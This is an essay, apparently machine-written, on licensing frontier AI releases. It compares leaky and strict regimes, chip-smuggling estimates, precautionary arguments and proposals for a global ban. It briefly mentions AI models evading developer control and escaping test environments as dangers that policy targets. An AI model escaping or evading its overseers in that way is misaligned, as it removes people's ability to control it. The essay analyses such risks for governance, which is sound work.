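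The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly says that the gate in a proposed American framework "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity". CAISI, the testing centre, would therefore need enough people and tools to keep pace with every frontier release. Its present budget is $10 million a year, so the gate would probably start out closer to the understaffed row than the well-staffed one.

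Counting all 100 models as equally dangerous understates the gate's value if the models it misses are mostly weak ones. Suppose the 80 models under the gate account for 95 per cent of the total danger, and the 95 under the leaky regime account for 99 per cent. The gate then needs to stop only about 57 per cent of the models it covers to match the leaky regime.

### When correction comes too late

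The leaky regime's 52 successes include models that officials hold back before launch and models that they withdraw or restrict afterwards. The last row of the table assumes that half of the successes come after release, too late to undo the harm. On that assumption, the regime prevents the harm from only about 26 dangerous releases, fewer than even the understaffed gate. The gate needs to stop only 33 per cent of the models it covers to prevent more harm than the leaky regime.

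The understaffed gate prevents more catastrophic releases than the leaky regime if more than about 39 per cent of the leaky regime's successes come too late. So the choice between them can depend less on how many dangerous models officials find than on whether officials find them in time to act.

Whether a leaky regime prevents more harm than a strict gate depends on the kind of danger and the kind of release. If a hosted model can break into software, its developer can switch it off while software companies repair the flaws it found. Nobody can take back instructions for making a pathogen, or weights that are already public. A leaky regime could therefore be the better choice for hosted models with cyber abilities and the worse one for open-weight models with biological abilities, even if officials ran it equally well in both cases.

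Drug regulation offers some evidence that acting late is harder. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) finds that the Food and Drug Administration has most power before a drug goes on sale, with "a significant drop" afterwards in both its ability to act and its record of acting successfully. Once a drug is on sale, the company no longer needs the agency's approval and has revenue to defend. The comparison may overstate the problem for hosted models, which are easier to recall than pills. Anthropic switched off Fable for every customer on the day the government's order arrived.

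### Export controls on AI chips

No leaky regime for AI models has run long enough for anyone to measure what gets past it. The closest measured case is the American control of AI chips. Since October 2022, companies have needed a licence to sell the most advanced chips to China. This is a gate in law, but many people break the rule, so the case shows what a leaky regime can achieve.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought computing power equal to 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips into China by the end of 2025. That would be about a third of China's total. The 90 per cent range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI worked from both ends of the trade:

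- **Chips leaving legal channels.** Indictments and news investigations describe the diversion of nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. After allowing for false allegations and undetected cases, Epoch AI gets about 530,000.
- **Chips on sale in China.** Multiplying the number of grey-market sellers by their likely sales gives about 700,000.

The two results are close, which is encouraging, but both rest on guesses. The estimate from diverted chips assumes that about 25 per cent of diversion comes to light, which Epoch AI based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The estimate from sales borrows much of its method from the American think tank CNAS (2025), which put smuggling in 2024 at about 140,000 chips, so neither of these estimates independently confirms the other. Customs records are a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded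 $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of corresponding exports.

A newer, much higher estimate came in November 2026, when the research firm SemiAnalysis said that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware had reached China. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* calculates that this could be 1.5 million chips of a recent type or 2.1 million of an older one. SemiAnalysis has not disclosed its conversion method or chip count, so its figure is hard to check.

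Despite this smuggling, China has a small share of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI calculated in October 2026 that, since 2022, 72 per cent of it has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China makes itself. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025, and that their share had been falling. That figure excludes smuggled chips, which would add about 3 percentage points on the central estimate, and chips rented abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which counts remote access, puts China's share at about an eighth.

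Nobody knows what the share would have been without the controls, but companies' export requests give a clue. Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies asked permission to ship 3.4 million advanced chips to China, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*. Most of these chips are roughly as fast as an H100 or faster, so six months of requests came to at least five times the central estimate of all smuggling up to the end of 2025. Companies may ask for more than they expect to sell, but smuggling still seems to have met only a small part of Chinese demand.

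This is decent evidence that a very leaky rule can still block most of what it targets. It is weaker evidence that the rule reduced danger, because the best Chinese open-weight models trail American ones by only months, even though Chinese developers have far less computing power.

Chips also have several features that models lack. The servers that hold them are heavy, use a lot of electricity and come from a few suppliers. Each smuggled server adds only a little to China's total, whereas a single leak of a model's weights can supply everyone. Koonin (2026), a physicist at the Hoover Institution, argues that AI enforcement is fundamentally different from earlier controls on technology with both civilian and military uses, because it is difficult to verify what developers do. The record of chip controls is therefore better evidence about licensing data centres than about licensing the release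 of weights.

### Effects that the count leaves out

The 100-model count assumes that the rules don't change what companies do or where they do it, but the chip controls did change companies' behavior. Until recently, the controls restricted where a chip went, not who used it, so a customer in Shenzhen could legally log in to Nvidia chips in Malaysia, as The Straits Times' *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips* explains. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (2026) puts the amount available to Chinese renters between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. If the low figure is right and Chinese companies use most of that compute, legal avoidance has mattered about as much as smuggling.

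There are only predictions about how licensing would affect where AI developers release their models. The R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”* (2023) predicted that developers would move to other jurisdictions if audits became too burdensome, but gave no example of one that had. A strict gate would presumably drive away more developers than a lighter regime. The well-staffed gate could lose about 22 of its 80 models before the leaky regime did as well.

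A leaky regime may improve as failures reveal its gaps. After American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro in March 2026, reports emerged that Nvidia had drawn up a list of approved Asian customers and sent staff to inspect their data centres. More than half of its former customers in the region did not make the list, and suppliers in China ran out of chips, according to Soha's *Chip AI vẫn tuồn vào Trung Quốc suốt nhiều năm*, a Vietnamese article relaying Financial Times reporting.

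AI regulators learn less when companies don't tell them what went wrong. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says that OpenAI did not report an incident at RubyGems, a store of software packages, in May 2026. The company has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. Uncertainty about which incidents the law covers may be part of the reason. Strict gates can also produce knowledge. The AI Now Institute credits the FDA's approval process with making companies find out how their drugs work, so neither regime clearly has the advantage in learning.

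Strict rules also attract requests for exceptions, because each refusal costs somebody a lot of money. President Trump cleared Nvidia's H200 chip for China in December 2025, with a 25 per cent fee for the government. The next month, officials began deciding such licences case by case instead of presuming they would refuse them, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. By the end of May they had approved 879,000 chips, more than the central estimate of everything smuggled up to the end of 2025. Very few had shipped by July, and Nvidia says it has since stopped. Still, the approvals could have let through more computing power in six months than smugglers had in years. There is no comparable record of waivers for frontier models, though a licence that delayed a flagship launch would surely create the same pressure.

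A second check helps less if it relies on the same evidence as the first. If two independent checks each miss 30 per cent of dangerous models, 9 per cent get past both, but 30 per cent do if both checks rely on the same flawed evidence. In the Supermicro case, the accused allegedly peeled the labels off real servers with a hair dryer and stuck them on dummies, so that inspectors found the right serial numbers in the right place. The companies often left these inspections to their local sales staff, and prosecutors have accused some inspectors of conspiring with smugglers, according to GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have*.

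Different evidence might have exposed the scheme. Officials say Nvidia should have noticed that the buyer had far too little data-centre space for its servers, though Nvidia disputes that this was a warning sign (Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*). Nobody has measured how often tests of frontier models fail together. A gate that depends on one set of tests is vulnerable to such failures, but so is a leaky regime whose auditors, supervisors and insurers all rely on the developer's results.

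### False assurance

A licence could make its holder less careful if it limited liability in court, and a company sued over an approved model would cite the approval in its defence. The US Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that FDA approval before sale blocks many state-law claims against makers of medical devices, but a year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, it let a patient's claim over the warnings on an approved drug stand. How far an AI licence protected its holder would depend on the wording of the statute.

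Some proposals offer that protection deliberately. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, proposes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that developers who volunteer for certification by approved private bodies should be protected from lawsuits over what their customers do with the models. This gives companies a good reason to join but removes some of their reason to do more than the certificate requires. The Institute for Security and Technology opposes blanket protection for severe harms and sees liability as the way to give companies consequences for neglecting their other duties. It concedes that nobody has yet turned this principle into a workable standard. A sensible compromise would let a developer use its licence as evidence of care without giving the developer immunity.

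Customers and investors can also rely too heavily on a certificate. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, recalls that before the financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage-backed securities, and many risky securities got top grades. Many investors bought them because of those grades. By contrast, insurers and doctors sometimes refuse drugs that the FDA has approved. AI Now Institute describes these insurers and doctors as a second line of defence, but considers the equivalent checks on AI immature.

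No one has measured whether approval makes people careless about AI models, so we can only ask how large the effect would have to be to cancel a gate's advantage. The well-staffed gate would have to increase the number of dangerous models by about 70 per cent before as many got out as under the leaky regime. The understaffed gate would be worse than having no rules if it increased the number by 47 per cent. A leaky regime can create false assurance too, but people are less likely to treat a published safety plan than a licence as an official finding that a model is safe. Either kind of regulator could reduce the problem by disclosing what it did not test.

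### The case for licensing

People who favour licensing tend to worry most about irreversible harm and to believe that a government could build a competent agency. The AI Now Institute supplies much of their case by arguing that companies comply best when they can't enter the market without approval, but it doesn't endorse a new AI agency. It thinks FDA-style approval works best for particular applications, where officials can check whether a product is safe and effective for its purpose. It warns that listing the possible harms of the underlying models in advance may be too difficult.

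The bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban superintelligence and set up a strict gate for advanced models below that level. Companies would need authorisation to develop these models and approval before deploying them, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. A new Department of Artificial Intelligence could order a dangerous system off the internet, and people who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. The department would have complete access to developers' computer systems and data centres, and its head could adjust the definition of "advanced", writes Wilkins (2026) in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*. These powers would deal with much of the problem of access and penalties, but the department would still have to hire people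 who could use them well, and much would depend on who ran it.

### Private verification and resilience

The R Street Institute objects that AI has uses in every industry, so an AI agency would either duplicate existing regulators or become a regulator of the whole economy. It would rather leave medical AI to medical regulators and transport AI to transport regulators. This makes sense for a self-driving car, but it leaves unclear who should stop a general model from helping someone make a pathogen, since that danger exists before any industry uses the model.

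Ball, in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, takes that kind of danger more seriously but still opposes licensing. He doubts that one body could understand all the risks of a general-purpose technology, expects the industry and its opponents to put political pressure on that body, and thinks a licence concentrates too much power. He favours disclosure, government tests for national-security risks, and private organisations that check whether developers' safeguards work as claimed. In a Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball (2025) and a co-author argue for rules that apply to large developers as companies, so that officials would not have to decide model by model what the rules cover.

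The events of June 2026 strengthened Ball's objection. His Hyperdimensional essay of that month, *What Should Be Done*, argues that the government's nominally voluntary tests had become compulsory approval in practice. According to SmarterX, he would instead have government-certified auditors check each developer against its own published safety framework. Those auditors couldn't stop a release. *Liability for Misuse of Models* points out that the bodies setting the standards in Ball's private system would themselves need a government licence, so the risk of capture would partly move to whoever licensed them.

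*Regulatory Markets* also favours licensed private regulators, because legislatures struggle to turn their aims into technical rules and industry standards lack democratic authority. One of its two writers, Jack Clark, co-founded Anthropic, which such regulators would oversee. In *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*, Leicht likes Ball's plan for AI that companies develop in an ordinary market, but sees limits once systems become transformative or governments treat them as a security matter, and those are the systems people most often propose to license.

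Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think policymakers should spend less effort on controlling models and more on withstanding the harm people do with them. *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's slides on their joint work, summarises the advice as "Improve resilience, promote diffusion". Resilience here means defences such as secure software and good disease surveillance. These defences work against any model, including one from a country with no rules, and don't depend on a regulator spotting the danger first.

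In the 100-model example, if better defences halved each model's chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk with no release rules would fall from 63 to 39 per cent, about what the leaky regime achieves. Adding the leaky regime would cut it to 21 per cent, and adding a well-staffed gate instead would cut it to 13 per cent. However, defences may not be ready in time, even if AI takes decades to transform society, as Narayanan expects. An attacker can use a new model on the day it comes out, without waiting for the rest of the economy to adopt it, and defences against an engineered pathogen could take much longer to build than the model took to train.

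### A narrow gate with broad supervision

Several proposals combine a power to block a few models with lighter duties for many. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working in September 2026 on a bill that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

Anthropic's more detailed draft bill would create an emergency power to block models rather than require approval before release. The government could ask a court to block a model only over the danger of a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's control. Registered evaluators would periodically examine companies and their models. If they found such a danger to be imminent, they would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing the assessment. Developers could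 pay the evaluators as long as the fee didn't depend on the result, CNA reports. No other federal agency could suspend a model, which would protect Anthropic from another order like the one in June. The bill would also override some state laws.

The 100-model example could include a true gate for a small number of models. Suppose the understaffed agency examines only the 30 models whose release would be hardest to undo, which gives it nearly three times as long for each. If it misses dangers only because it lacks time, and each extra hour removes the same share of the remaining chance of a miss, it will stop about 22 of the 30 (74 per cent). The leaky regime covers another 65 models and stops about 36 of them (55 per cent).

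| Design | Models stopped if every correction comes in time | Models stopped if half the leaky regime's successes come too late |
|---|---|---|
| Understaffed gate | 32 | 32 |
| Leaky regime | 52 | 26 |
| Narrow gate with a leaky regime for the rest | 58 | 40 |
| Well-staffed gate | 72 | 72 |

The combination does better than either imperfect regime in both columns, but it needs the staff of both. It should do even better than its figure in the last column, because the models most likely to cause irreversible harm would go through the gate, and fewer of the leaky regime's successes would come too late. A government that could adequately staff a broad gate, and keep it staffed, would do better still.

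Officials would have to choose the 30 models before testing them. They can't reliably predict which will be most dangerous, but they can require developers to say whether they plan to publish the weights. The gate could apply to sufficiently capable models whose weights will be published, and to hosted models that show worrying biological abilities in early tests. Other hosted models could launch under supervision if their developers show they can shut the models down and protect the weights from theft.

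## The objection that one catastrophic release is too many

The comparison of regimes so far has treated catastrophe as something to make less likely. Some people reject that way of thinking. An airline regulator can reasonably prefer twenty crashes to thirty, they would say, but no government should settle for a particular chance that civilisation ends. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

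1. One release of a frontier model could end civilisation or cripple it.
2. Nobody could repair that loss or compensate anyone for it.
3. A regime that knowingly lets some dangerous models through will sooner or later let through one of these.
4. A leaky regime is therefore unacceptable.

The conclusion also needs an unstated assumption, that some other regime would do better. Most of the dispute turns on whether one would.

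### Who argues this

The campaign group ControlAI states the first premise in its *2025 AI Action Plan Comments* (2025), where it compares building AI that matches human abilities with building the Doomsday Machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, because the danger would be the same whoever built it. The Common Dreams opinion piece, which argued that nobody can pay for a catastrophe afterwards, relies on the second premise and adds that the public "bears the catastrophic risk without ever having been asked."

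Scher, Abecassis and colleagues state the conclusion most bluntly in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*: "A 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable." They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about AI. They point out that governments already impose strict precautions, as in the nuclear industry, against risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would cause vastly fewer deaths.

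The nuclear comparison is fair, but nuclear regulators don't demand zero risk. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of one damaged core per 10,000 years of reactor operation. At that rate, the country's roughly 95 reactors would have about a 9 per cent chance of at least one damaged core in a decade. A government that followed nuclear practice would also accept some risk from AI, but it would set a far lower figure because the possible harm is far greater.

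Scher and colleagues also limit the first premise. They think humanity would probably survive the misuse of AI for cyberattacks or new biological weapons, though the harm could be terrible. They expect permanent loss if superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, pursued its own goals. The first two premises are therefore most convincing for a kind of system nobody has shown to exist yet. An epidemic that killed millions would also be irreversible for its victims, but the survivors could still change the rules.

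The people most convinced by this objection do not necessarily want licensing. Scher and colleagues reject it because nobody, "including regulators", knows how to make very advanced AI share human values. If they are right, even strict licensing could allow a catastrophic release, so it would be as unacceptable as a weakly enforced regime.

### How small risks add up

The formula used for the hundred dangerous models works for any chance *q* per release. Over *n* independent releases, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

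1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

| Chance per release | Chance over 100 releases | Chance over 1,000 releases |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | More than 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

If each release carries a one in a thousand risk of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe over a hundred releases is nearly one in ten. Keeping that chance under 1 per cent would require a risk of about 0.01 per cent per release. Eight models came out in ten days in mid-November 2026, and even at a quarter of that pace, a hundred releases would take only about sixteen months.

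The third premise is therefore correct about any regime with a fixed chance of failure, since the total chance of failure approaches certainty as releases continue. That includes a strict gate that sometimes makes mistakes. In the hundred-model example, the well-staffed gate left a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe. To keep that chance to 1 per cent, a regime could let only one of the hundred through. Anyone who rejects the leaky regime because it will eventually fail must also reject the well-staffed gate.

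Whether a catastrophe eventually happens also depends on how the risk changes over time. If the risk starts at 0.1 per cent per release and halves after every hundred releases, the chance of a catastrophe never exceeds about 18 per cent, however many models companies release. If it doubles after every hundred instead, the chance reaches about 50 per cent after three hundred releases. Better tests and defences lower the risk while more capable models raise it, and nobody knows which effect will be larger.

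The releases may not be independent either. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that frontier models are dangerous in a way everybody has missed, so that each release carries a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe, and a 90 per cent chance that they carry no risk. The average risk is still 0.1 per cent per release, but the chance of at least one catastrophe in a hundred releases is about 6 per cent, rather than the 9.5 per cent it would be if the releases were independent. That is still high, and a regulator would learn a great deal by finding out whether the models are dangerous in this way.

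### What a clean record can prove

A regulator might hope to show that its releases are safe enough by pointing to a long record without a catastrophe. Statisticians have a shortcut for judging such records, called the rule of three. If an event hasn't happened in *n* independent trials, one can be 95 per cent confident that its rate is below about 3/*n*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who were reporting operations with no deaths or complications at all. The 3 comes from asking what rate would produce a clean run only 5 per cent of the time:

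(1 − *q*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *nq* ≈ 3

A regulator would need about 30,000 releases without a catastrophe to show that the rate of catastrophe per release is below 0.01 per cent. At a hundred frontier releases a year, that would take 300 years. A hundred releases without a catastrophe show only that the rate is below about 3 per cent, and at that rate the next hundred would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one catastrophe.

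Even 30,000 trials may be too few, because the rule assumes that the trials are alike, and a model more capable than any before it is not another trial of the same kind. Developers could run 30,000 tests on one model quickly, but these would measure how often it fails in tests, which may differ from how often it fails in use. Engineers have the same trouble with software that must almost never fail. Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, look back after twenty years at their work on the problem, which covered evidence from testing, backup systems and good engineering practice. Each kind of evidence ran into limits as the requirements got stricter.

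So a good record can't give the guarantee that the objector wants, whichever regime produced it. A company can't treat three years without a catastrophe as proof of safety, but the lack of proof doesn't show that the risk is high. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that people who base decisions on the 95 per cent limit, as a cautious estimate, may decide badly. Its advice is "It is better to be candid than conservative", which means using everything one knows about the risk as well as the record.

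Unfortunately, people's beliefs about AI differ enormously. One official might start by putting the chance of catastrophe at one in a hundred per release, and be about as confident as if the estimate rested on a hundred past releases. Another might start at one in ten thousand, and be as confident as if it rested on ten thousand. After a hundred releases without a catastrophe, a standard statistical update lowers the first official's estimate to one in two hundred and barely changes the second's. Although they have seen the same evidence, their estimates still differ by a factor of about fifty, and their disagreement about whether to allow the next release comes almost entirely from what they believed beforehand.

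### Judging by the worst outcome

One way to choose when probabilities are this uncertain is *maximin*, a rule that ignores them and picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The philosopher John Rawls defended it for people choosing the basic principles of a society without knowing their place in it. The economist John Harsanyi replied in 1975, in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, that the rule "would lead to absurd decisions". He imagines a New Yorker choosing between a tedious, badly paid job at home and a much better one in Chicago. Taking the Chicago job means catching a plane that might crash, so maximin requires the New Yorker to take the bad job, however small the chance of a crash.

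A defender of maximin can reply that the risk of a flight is known and tiny, while the risk of frontier AI is not. But maximin has a more basic problem here, which we can see by applying it to the regimes in the hundred-model example.

| Regime | Worst outcome | Chance of it |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | Catastrophe | 63% |
| Understaffed gate | Catastrophe | 50% |
| Leaky regime | Catastrophe | 38% |
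| Well-staffed gate | Catastrophe | 25% |

Someone using maximin looks only at the middle column, where every entry is the same. The rule therefore treats having no rules as no worse than a well-staffed licensing regime. It could favor a regime only if that regime had no chance of ending in catastrophe.

Stephen Gardiner's *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) tries to defend the rule by limiting when it applies. Following Rawls, Gardiner thinks maximin is reasonable when people lack reliable probabilities, care little about what they could gain above the guaranteed minimum, and could not accept the worst outcomes of the other options. The threat must also be realistic, so a merely imaginable disaster doesn't count.

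The lack of probabilities clearly applies to AI. It is more doubtful that people care little about the gains, since someone with an incurable disease may care a great deal about what better models could discover. The guaranteed minimum is the main difficulty, because Gardiner's conditions support taking the safe option when there is one, and a choice between two regimes that can both fail doesn't include one. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes that Gardiner found a single principle behind our intuitions, and suggests that a handful of separate practices from navigation explain them better.

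Official versions of the precautionary principle are weaker. The Rio Declaration of 1992, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, says that governments should not put off cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage because they lack full scientific certainty. This is a good answer to anyone who wants to wait for proof before regulating AI, but it doesn't help in choosing between a gate and a leaky regime, because both involve acting before there is proof.

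The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has criticized the stronger versions of the precautionary principle because they forbid everything. A new medicine may kill people, but so may withholding it. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Sunstein keeps a narrower principle for catastrophes, which lets regulators take special measures against a catastrophic risk even if they can't assign it a probability, provided they consider what the measures cost and whether they create catastrophic risks of their own. Carpenter and Ezell, who draw on Sunstein, add that anyone imagining the worst outcome from AI should also imagine how people would respond to it.

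### Giving catastrophe overriding weight

An objector can give up maximin and still insist that catastrophe matters far more than anything else. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023), by Lara Buchak, describes two ways to justify this view. One is to dislike unknown probabilities, and the other is to give worse outcomes more weight even when the probabilities are known. Buchak considers the second a better basis for precaution. Unlike maximin, either approach can give the worst case extra weight without ignoring the other outcomes.

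Suppose a leaky regime leaves a chance *a* of catastrophe and a strict gate leaves a chance *b*. Let *L* be the badness of the catastrophe and *D* the value of everything else that the leaky regime does better, such as cheaper and more useful products. The gate is the better choice when

(*a* − *b*) × *L* > *D*

If *a* is greater than *b*, a large enough *L* always justifies the gate. But if *b* is greater than *a*, the left side is negative and a larger *L* strengthens the case against the gate. The residual risk is 50 per cent under the understaffed gate and 38 per cent under the leaky regime, so someone who thinks extinction is a million times worse than any other loss should favour the leaky regime even more strongly. Giving catastrophe overriding weight means choosing the regime with the lower residual risk, whichever that is.

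The economist Martin Weitzman's 2009 paper, *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, gives a mathematical reason to worry about the most extreme disasters. Suppose, as a simple case, that a disaster ten times as bad is always one tenth as likely. Every size of disaster then adds the same amount to the expected loss, and if there is no largest size, the total has no limit. A cost–benefit analysis would depend almost entirely on disasters for which nobody has any data. Weitzman included runaway computer systems in his list of catastrophes comparable to extreme climate change.

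The economist William Nordhaus objected that Weitzman's result holds only under special assumptions about how likely and how bad the extremes are. For AI, the loss presumably has a limit, human extinction, though people disagree widely about how to value that. Even an infinite expected loss would not favor a gate, because if the expected loss is infinite under both regimes, the calculation can't rank them. Weitzman's argument is more useful as a reason to compare how two regimes treat the most dangerous models, rather than how many models each one stops.

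The philosopher Nick Bostrom comes closest to defending the claim that a catastrophe will eventually happen. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, as nuclear weapons might have done if anyone could have made them in a kitchen. Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological progress will at some point make devastation extremely likely, unless the world acquires much stronger policing and global governance. He doesn't claim to know that this is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

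If some future model is a black ball, the third premise holds whether or not a licensing regime is leaky. One country's licence would only ensure that the model didn't come from that country.

### Pressure to close the gaps

Objectors can reasonably reply that this arithmetic compares regimes at only one moment. A government that officially accepts gaps may lose the will to close them. The opinion piece in Common Dreams describes how this could happen. Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade, about 80 per cent of it under contracts it can't cancel. A company that must pay for its computers whether or not it uses them has strong reasons to fight any later rule that would slow it down. Once pension funds own its shares, millions of savers will have the same reasons. The article's remedy is a licence that lets officials order a pause whatever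 those contracts say.

In a 2026 letter calling for a pause, Senator Sanders cites promises that he accuses AI companies of betraying. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause if its models outgrew its safety procedures. In 2025 Meta said it would stop developing a model that reached its critical risk threshold if it couldn't reduce the risk, and OpenAI made a similar promise. These examples suggest that commitments weaken once they become expensive. But the promises were strict, so they also suggest that strict wording doesn't hold unless somebody enforces it.

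The history of drug approval is more worrying for people who hope to tighten an imperfect regime gradually. Congress took both of its big steps after disasters. It required review before sale after a poisonous medicine killed about a hundred Americans, and proof that drugs work after thalidomide caused birth defects in thousands of babies abroad. Each disaster was small enough for the country to learn from. If the first AI disaster is too large for that, legislators will have to tighten the rules before it happens. They could provide for this in the original law, for example by making the duties stricter on fixed dates unless legislators vote to stop it.

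Objectors also point out that a weak gate can be strengthened, which can change the result. Suppose that ten of the hundred dangerous models appear each year for ten years, and the gate covers eight of each ten. It stops 40 per cent of the models it covers in the first year, improves by ten percentage points a year and levels off at 90 per cent. Over the decade it stops 60 models, compared with 52 under a leaky regime that never improves. But its total moves ahead only in the seventh year, and it never moves ahead if the agency's budget stays flat, as the American testing centre's has. The choice therefore depends on when the most dangerous models arrive and whether anyone will pay for the improvement.

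### Forbidding release until the capacity exists

The most serious reply is that releases can wait while the agency is still weak. Under a *conditional ban*, companies may not release a covered model, or in some versions may not train it, until the government can examine it properly. A shortage of examiners would then cause delay instead of bad approvals, which is an advantage over a licensing system whose overworked officials feel they must keep up.

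ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes three licences. Developers would need one to train a model with more than 10^25 operations. Data centres would need another if they could perform more than 10^17 operations a second, roughly the capacity of a hundred H100 chips. Companies that build on a licensed model would need a third, which would be automatic if they didn't make the model much more capable. Certain abilities, including self-improvement and escape from a test environment, would be illegal in a model of any size. Nobody could develop or deploy a system without a safety case showing that it won't use the abilities that worry the regulator. ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* would require companies to show this before they run a model.

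A ban in one country would not achieve much, however. Suppose it covers the same 80 of the hundred models as the gate and stops 95 per cent of those 80. That leaves 24 models and a 21 per cent chance of catastrophe, slightly below the well-staffed gate's 25 per cent, because most of the remaining danger comes from the 20 models that neither rule covers. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, it might gain around six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries might gain a couple of years before somebody else did.

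They therefore want an agreement led by the United States and China that extends to every country. Its main rules show how much enforcement a real ban needs:

| What the agreement controls | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training | Banned above 10^24 operations; allowed with approval and monitoring between 10^22 and 10^24 |
| Chips | No more than the equivalent of 16 H100s together outside a monitored site |
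| Research | Banned if it advances towards superintelligence or would make violations harder to detect |
| Countries that refuse | Export controls, then sanctions, then other means of disrupting their work |

The training limit of 10^24 operations is low. Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot has already released, took nearly six times as many. The limit on chips has to be low too, because by a rough calculation 6,600 H100s could complete a run of 10^24 operations in under a week. That is only 1 per cent of the computing power that smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025, on Epoch AI's central estimate. Inspectors would have to find existing chips as well as count new ones, and at first they would need continuous physical access to them.

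Banning research is the most drastic part of the proposal. Scher and colleagues call such restrictions "normally a bad idea", but they cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, what takes 10^24 operations today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and below 10^22 nobody would have to ask permission or accept monitoring. An article in Persuasion argues from the same trend that governments should act soon, because they can watch superintelligence projects while these are industrial in size but may not be able to later. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the banned research, so officials could interview them and protect those who report violations. That might be feasible, but governments would have to monitor what scientists think about.

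*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the campaign around the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would similarly oblige every country to prevent the development of superintelligence. It cites the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has 191 parties. The precedent is encouraging but doesn't quite support the objection, because India, Pakistan and North Korea have all tested nuclear weapons since the treaty took effect in 1970. Many people still regard it as one of the most successful treaties ever made, because far more countries could have built a bomb than did.

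Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement could also fail, because of countries outside it or secret projects inside it. They accept that leaders might have to weigh the danger of a covert project against the danger of abandoning the agreement. Those leaders would then be comparing residual risks, as everyone else does. Scher and colleagues also admit that the political will for the agreement doesn't exist, and suggest starting with less demanding steps such as transparency.

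A conditional ban also needs a condition that somebody could meet. Scher and colleagues suggest requiring a strong research field with years of success, agreement that its methods work, and controls on misuse. If a government demanded proof that each release carried a risk below 0.01 per cent, the ban would be permanent, because the proof would need a record of past releases, which nobody could collect while releases were illegal.

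It could ask for a more modest test of the examiners themselves. Researchers could secretly train 300 models with hidden dangerous abilities and mix them with harmless ones. If the examiners caught all 300, the rule of three implies that they would miss fewer than about 1 per cent of dangers of that kind. Real dangers may be of another kind, and 300 such models would be expensive even if they were small. But an agency could pass or fail this test within a few years, and the result would be much better evidence of its readiness than a budget figure or a minister's opinion.

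### Extreme risks from strict control

The first two premises are about irreparable losses, and AI is not the only thing that could cause them. A dictatorship with total surveillance and no rivals might last for centuries. Bostrom recognises that the policing and global governance that could save a vulnerable world might also make such a regime possible. Anyone who thinks a small chance of permanent loss is unacceptable has to count the risk of such a dictatorship too.

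Suppose, using invented figures, that over a decade a leaky regime leaves a 4 per cent chance of a catastrophic release and a 0.5 per cent chance of lasting tyranny, while a strict global ban leaves 1 per cent and 4 per cent. The ban is much safer against releases but slightly worse overall. If safeguards against tyranny cut that 4 per cent to 2 per cent, the ban becomes clearly better. Supporters of a ban therefore have as much reason to work on those safeguards as on the ban itself.

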